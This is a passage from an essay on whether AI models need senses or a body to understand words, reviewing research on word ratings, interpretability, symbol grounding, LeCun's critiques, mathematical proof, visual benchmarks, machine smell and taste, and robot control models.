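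Differences in style could explain much of the result. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and a lexicographer asked about "art" might also offer more synonyms and fewer memories than most people. The 0.97 figure also comes from comparing groups, in which individual habits average out. Asking one model the same question ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people, and Chlapanis and colleagues don't say how well a single person would match the group. In the first experiment, the people answered in German while the models received English translations, but the similar results of the second experiment suggest that this made little difference.

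When the researchers asked models to rate words directly, the gap was much smaller. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to colour, emotion or time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The main text gives the correlation between two groups of people as about 0.89, but an appendix gives it as about 0.78, which would leave hardly any gap.

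These ratings also update the findings of Xu and colleagues. On the scales for colour, touch, sound, visual form, and taste and smell, the leading models had average correlations with people of between 0.84 and 0.89. Larger models did much better on these scales than small ones. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09, and the largest scored 0.70. Movement remained difficult. On the only movement scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12, and the best model, a mid-sized version of Gemma, scored 0.69. The two studies used different words and questions, so we can't compare their numbers directly. But the studies suggest that text, perhaps with some help from pictures, is enough to predict how people relate words to the senses, and that movement is a more lasting weakness.

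### Looking for the senses inside a model

Chlapanis and colleagues then looked inside two versions of Gemma 3 for signs of these categories. The vector that a model computes for a context mixes many kinds of information together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate them. It rewrites each vector x as a sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

in which the d's are fixed directions, called features, and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given x. With luck, each feature corresponds to something we can recognise, such as sound or social life.

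To find the relevant features, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write sentences that ended in a known noun. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active as Gemma was about to supply it. They then checked whether the activity of these features in other contexts followed people's ratings of the 751 nouns. For most scales, including the sensory ones, the best feature's activity had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with people's ratings. For some scales, it matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did.

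As with the squares of the Othello board, a feature may be present without the model using it, so the researchers also changed the features. When they held the social feature at a high level, the smaller model listed 14.7% more social properties. Doing the same with the sensory feature produced 5.3% more properties about sensing and acting. The features therefore affect what the model writes, though some also respond to words outside their category. On the model account of understanding, this is modest evidence that a language model represents which words relate to the senses. It doesn't show that the model represents how lemon differs from vinegar, let alone that it re-runs the taste of either, as Barsalou thinks people do.

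### From a scene to a word

All of these comparisons involve words without the things they describe. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) traced how a network learns to connect a word with its surroundings. The researchers trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn any link between the "book" in the scene and the "book" in speech.

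After training, the researchers tested 100 nouns. They gave the network a scene containing a book, followed by the start of a sentence such as "I love this", and measured the probability of the spoken word "book". They then replaced the book in the scene with something else, such as a toy. The benefit of the matching scene is

G = log(P(spoken "book" | book in the scene) / P(spoken "book" | toy in the scene))

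If the probability were 2% with the book and 0.5% with the toy, G would be log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers averaged G over all the nouns and many scenes. This average grew steadily during training for transformers, but hardly at all for an older kind of network that has to compress everything it has read into a running summary.

Learning that the two tokens for a noun such as "book" often occur close together can't fully explain the networks' benefit. Early in training, the benefit was largest for nouns whose two tokens appeared together most often, but this connection later weakened while the average benefit kept growing.

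The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where it predicts the next one. These heads, in the middle of the network, carried information from the book in the scene to the point just before the spoken word. When the researchers switched them off, the average surprisal of the correct word (−log P) rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which means the network predicted it less well. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference.

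This is better evidence of a mechanism than any correlation with human ratings, because when the researchers intervened in the network, its predictions got worse. But the scenes in this version were also words, written by the people who transcribed the conversations. Wu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the result as binding symbols to other symbols.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network trained only on images turned each photograph into vectors, and the researchers created the mismatched scenes by using software to replace the object in the picture. The effect was smaller but followed the same course, and heads that carried information from the relevant part of the picture were again important. This comes close to Harnad's 1990 proposal that a network could learn which names go with which sensory images,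 but the experiment covers only the naming of visible things. A photograph of a lemon contains nothing that could connect "sour" with a taste, though the same kind of mechanism might make that connection if the network also received signals from a chemical sensor.

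## Performance with and without senses and a body

In its most modest form, the apple argument is a prediction that systems without senses or a body will do worse at some tasks. We can test it only if someone names the tasks in advance. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has named such tasks more often than most critics.

### Long division and a moving table

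In *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun (2022) argue that language carries only a small part of what people know. It is good at describing separate objects and how they relate, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the workings of a machine, or how to surf a wave. They compare a language model to a student who has picked up a professor's jargon without knowing what it means, except that the model does this in every subject. They accept that it has some genuine understanding, enough to explain a joke or solve a word problem, but predict that a system trained on language alone would fall far short of human intelligence however long it was trained.

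Their specific examples are now outdated. They wrote that a model could explain long division but not do it, that it could remember only about a paragraph, and that people could trick it by contradicting themselves every few minutes. Today's models can work through long divisions and keep track of several books at once. Developers achieved this partly by training models to write out intermediate steps and by increasing the amount of text they can process. Neither change gave the models senses or a body, so the lack of them can't have caused these failures. The broader prediction, about systems trained on language alone, is harder to judge because the leading models now learn from images too.

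In an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed this was so obvious that no text in the world explained it, and he predicted that not even a "GPT 5000" would ever learn it.

Chatbots now answer this question correctly, but they could have learned the answer from transcripts of the interview, so a less familiar problem is better evidence. USC's *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces one from 2023, in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and laid the laptop on the eggs. Probably no one had ever written instructions for that stack. A model may be able to learn a fact from texts that don't state it, though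 LeCun seems to have assumed otherwise. People write about coffee spilling on trains and plates sliding off trays, and a model may predict such stories better if it represents what is resting on what.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes this as a cycle. A critic shows that a new model fails at something trivial and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A larger model then does it, and the critics look for a slightly less trivial task. The post names the psychologist Gary Marcus as the usual critic. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls saying in December 2022 that ChatGPT didn't understand the physical world, and he holds three years later that making models larger has not solved the problem. The reversals give us reason to distrust inferring from one model's failure that no model without a body could succeed, but they can't show that no task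 requires senses or a body.

### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun has also argued that text contains too little data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from 2024, he estimates that a large model trains on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the flow of data along the optic nerve at 20 million bytes per second. The totals are as follows:

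Model: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has received about 58 times as much data, or 50 times with LeCun's rounding.

The ratio depends heavily on the estimates. Alibaba trained its model Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, which would reduce the ratio to 16. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun has also said that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the biggest language model, which would reduce the ratio to one.

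A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure knowledge. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the data is repetition. The sentence "The apple fell" takes 14 bytes, while a video of the same event can take millions. Fridman made a similar objection to LeCun, that language is already very compressed. LeCun answered that language only approximates what we perceive and imagine, and that we plan physical tasks with mental models that have little to do with words. That may be true, but the claim is about the kind of information that text leaves out, so a calculation of bytes doesn't support it.

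Blind children receive none of this visual data, yet their vocabulary is only about half a year behind on average. According to IBM, LeCun responds that they learn through touch. But some AI systems have now been trained on more visual data than any child receives. V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's group at Meta, learned from 100 years of video, according to Stellar Moments' summary of a discussion with him at Davos. That is about 55 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child is still far more competent in a kitchen.

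### Mathematics without a body

AI systems without bodies have had their clearest successes in mathematics, which some people think is rooted in the body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that we think of adding as putting piles of things together, and of numbers as points along a path. They also argued that we form the idea of infinity by imagining that an endless activity, such as walking on and on, has a final result. They concluded that the only mathematics we can know is shaped by human bodies and brains.

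In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. According to a Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct. Dozens of researchers had compiled the code, and separate programs had checked that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude also wrote a prose version but didn't publish it because it is more than 250,000 pages long.

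The proof is joint work by Claude and Alpöge, who has a body. But Claude must have done much of it, since writing out the prose version at ten pages a day would take a person 68 years.

This result is compatible with Lakoff and Núñez's thesis as an account of how people came to have mathematics. Claude learned from the writings of people who had counted on their fingers and walked along paths, and textbooks still describe sets as containing their members and sequences as approaching a limit. But the thesis is much harder to defend as an account of what doing mathematics requires, since Claude has had no such bodily experience.

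A defender could say that Claude inherited the metaphors from its training text, which would mean that a body is needed to start mathematics but not to take it up later. She could also say that Claude helped find the proof without understanding it, but then it is hard to say who does understand it. 科学网 reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects his colleagues to need a long time to digest the proof, and that Fields Medal winner James Maynard also thinks its ideas will take time to understand. If understanding a proof requires bodily metaphors, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed before anyone fully understood it, and finding it did not require that kind of understanding.

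LeCun explains this sort of success differently. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports his view that language models do well in a few areas where reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols. Mathematics fits that description. He still thinks such models will never manage everyday tasks that require common sense and planning. This explanation lets him keep his own position, but it conflicts with Lakoff and Núñez's. If manipulating symbols is enough for mathematical reasoning, then piles and paths are only aids for people.

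### Pictures that people find easy

Models that can help prove famous theorems still make mistakes about pictures that few children would make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text.

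Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The 73% also partly reflects how many of the questions include pictures. However, models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) looked for the causes of such failures in 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It attributed 53% of them to misperceiving something in plain view, such as the direction an object faces. Another 41% came from wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show, such as how many objects are hidden, and 5% came from faulty abstract reasoning. Models that failed the same task tended to fail for the same reason. On questions about what someone could do with an object, or whether it was within reach, the usual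 mistake was misjudging size and fit.

The models' weakness at judging whether a hand will fit through a gap may be the best evidence here that a body would help, since people seem to learn this by having hands. But the weakness could also come from how vision networks are trained. As LeCun described in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, researchers often train these networks on a picture together with a shifted or resized copy, and push the network to produce the same vector for both. A network trained this way learns to recognise an apple anywhere in a picture, but loses information about where the apple is and how big it is. AI companies rarely publish how they train their latest models, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from methods like this one. But these models already have a kind of sensory contact, and they use it badly.

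### Whether more senses improve thinking

The ability to process images lets a model answer questions about them, but it is less clear that this helps with other tasks. Chalmers pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 did about equally well on standard exams with and without this ability. On the American bar exam, OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 for both versions. The largest differences were modest. On the mathematics part of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools that includes charts, the version with images scored 163 and the version without them scored 157.

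Chalmers thinks we should expect this. Suppose we turn every picture in a multimodal model's training data into text and train a language model of the same size and design on that text. Both models then have the same information, so if they are powerful enough, they should do equally well on questions asked in words. He makes a similar point about Mary, the colour scientist. If she reasoned perfectly, seeing red might let her answer some questions about colour faster, but it is not clear that it would let her answer any new ones.

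Real models don't reason perfectly, and nobody gives them the same information as both text and sensory data. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas made a more controlled comparison in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023), training networks on text with and without matching pictures. The pictures helped the networks learn what words mean, but almost only when there was little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled the benefit. Bedny and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about blind people and colour.

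NVLM (2024), a larger model from the chip maker NVIDIA, seemed to gain more from training on images. NVIDIA reported that the model got better at text-only mathematics and programming questions after this training. But NVIDIA had also added high-quality text and many mathematics problems to the training data, so the images may have contributed little to the improvement.

### A machine that tastes apples

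No photograph can show a model what an apple tastes or smells like, but engineers have also built systems for taste and smell. Brian Lee and colleagues described one in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023). Their network predicts how a molecule smells from its structure. Take hexyl acetate, which contributes to the smell of apples. The network receives it as a diagram of ten atoms, eight of carbon and two of oxygen, with the bonds between them. Each atom starts with a vector that describes it, and the network repeatedly updates this vector using the vectors of the neighbouring atoms:

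h′ᵥ = f(hᵥ, Σ g(hᵤ))

Here hᵥ is the vector for atom v, the sum runs over every atom u bonded to v, and the network learns the functions f and g during training. After a few rounds, each atom's vector also depends on atoms further away. The network then combines all the vectors into one and uses it to estimate the probability of each of 138 descriptions, such as "apple".

The network learned from about 5,000 molecules that experts had already described. To test it, Lee's team had 15 trained people smell and describe 400 new ones. For 53% of the molecules, the network's description was closer to the group's average than a typical member's was. But the network's only input is a diagram of each molecule, so it has no more sensory contact with apples than a text-only model does.

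An electronic tongue has contact with what it analyses, through sensors that react to the chemicals in a liquid. A program learns which pattern of readings goes with which liquid. In 2006 Alisa Rudnitskaya and colleagues used one to analyse different varieties of apple. In 2024 a team at Pennsylvania State University, led by Saptarshi Das, connected a graphene sensor to a neural network that could detect watered-down milk and distinguish similar soft drinks. The network was about 80% accurate when the researchers chose which features of the signal it should use, and more than 95% accurate when it learned from the raw signal.

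These systems meet different readings of premise 1, the claim that understanding apples requires experience of apples:

| | Sensory contact | Embodiment | Felt experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts smells from diagrams | No | No | No sign of it |
| Electronic tongue | Yes, with any liquid that touches its sensors | No, because someone else brings the juice and the device does nothing with the result | No sign of it |
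| Person eating an apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If premise 1 requires only sensory contact, an electronic tongue that has sampled enough apples meets it, at least for taste. Hardly anyone would say the device understands apples, because it can only sort liquids. But if we connected it to a language model and trained them together, the model's word "sour" would be linked to acids in actual juice.

"Sweet" is more difficult, because sugar and the sweetener aspartame are chemically very different, and we group them by how they taste to us. A device that sorts liquids by their chemistry has no basis for grouping them unless someone who can taste labels the samples or engineers build its sensors from human taste receptors, as some have done. The smell network also depended on labels from people who can smell. So a machine with its own chemical sensors may still need people to teach it what counts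 as sweet.

### From a camera to a gripper

A robot might be able to pick an apple or decide to try another one, which an electronic tongue can't do. The usual controller is now a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Suppose we tell a robot running Google's RT-2 to pick up an apple. The model predicts tokens that stand for whole numbers from 0 to 255. These specify how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to turn it around three axes and how far to close it. If the numbers for sideways movement run from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, 192 means about 2.5 centimetres to the right. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model predicts the next movement.

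RT-2 can do this only a few times a second, so its motion is jerky. π0, the system that can fold laundry, plans about a second of movement at a time. It starts with 50 random movements and refines them together in ten steps until they form a smooth action.

RT-2 used some of what it had learned from text and images to control a robot. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock, although nobody had trained it on that task. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had learned mainly from robot data. But Google's researchers found that training on the web had taught it no new movements. It could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and instructions.

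Chalmers is more hopeful. He cites evidence that a language model's representations need only brief further training to guide a robot, and infers that there is no huge gulf between a language model's knowledge of facts and a robot's know-how. RT-2's results support him on choosing what to pick up, but the model learned how to pick it up from demonstrations.

Robots improved quickly in 2025. Robots running π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Fewer than 3% of the examples in the model's first stage of training showed robots of the same general type doing housework. The rest came from sources such as other kinds of robots and the web. When the developers left out the web data, the robots did worse mainly with unfamiliar objects.

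Later that year, the company trained a successor, π*0.6, on its own attempts and people's corrections as well as on demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled how much it got done in a given time and roughly halved its failures. This is direct evidence that acting and learning from the results improves performance, but it covers only physical tasks, where we would most expect an improvement.

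LeCun would have AI systems learn less from text and more from watching. As Stellar Moments describes his approach, V-JEPA 2 first learns from video how scenes change, and then needs surprisingly little further data, which can come from a simulation, to learn how a robot's movements change them. The robot can then plan tasks it has never practised, such as picking up a glass. LeCun thinks babies also learn mostly by observation, because they can hardly act in their first months. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated. His position therefore depends more on sensory contact than on having a body, although people often cite him in support of embodiment.

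None of these robots is close to matching a person's hands. The roboticist Brooks writes that humanoid robots are not about to replace people in physical work. Most vision-language-action models use camera images and the robot's joint positions, but no signals from touch. Someone peeling an apple feels the blade slip and loosens her grip before the flesh bruises, whereas a robot without touch can react only once the damage is visible.
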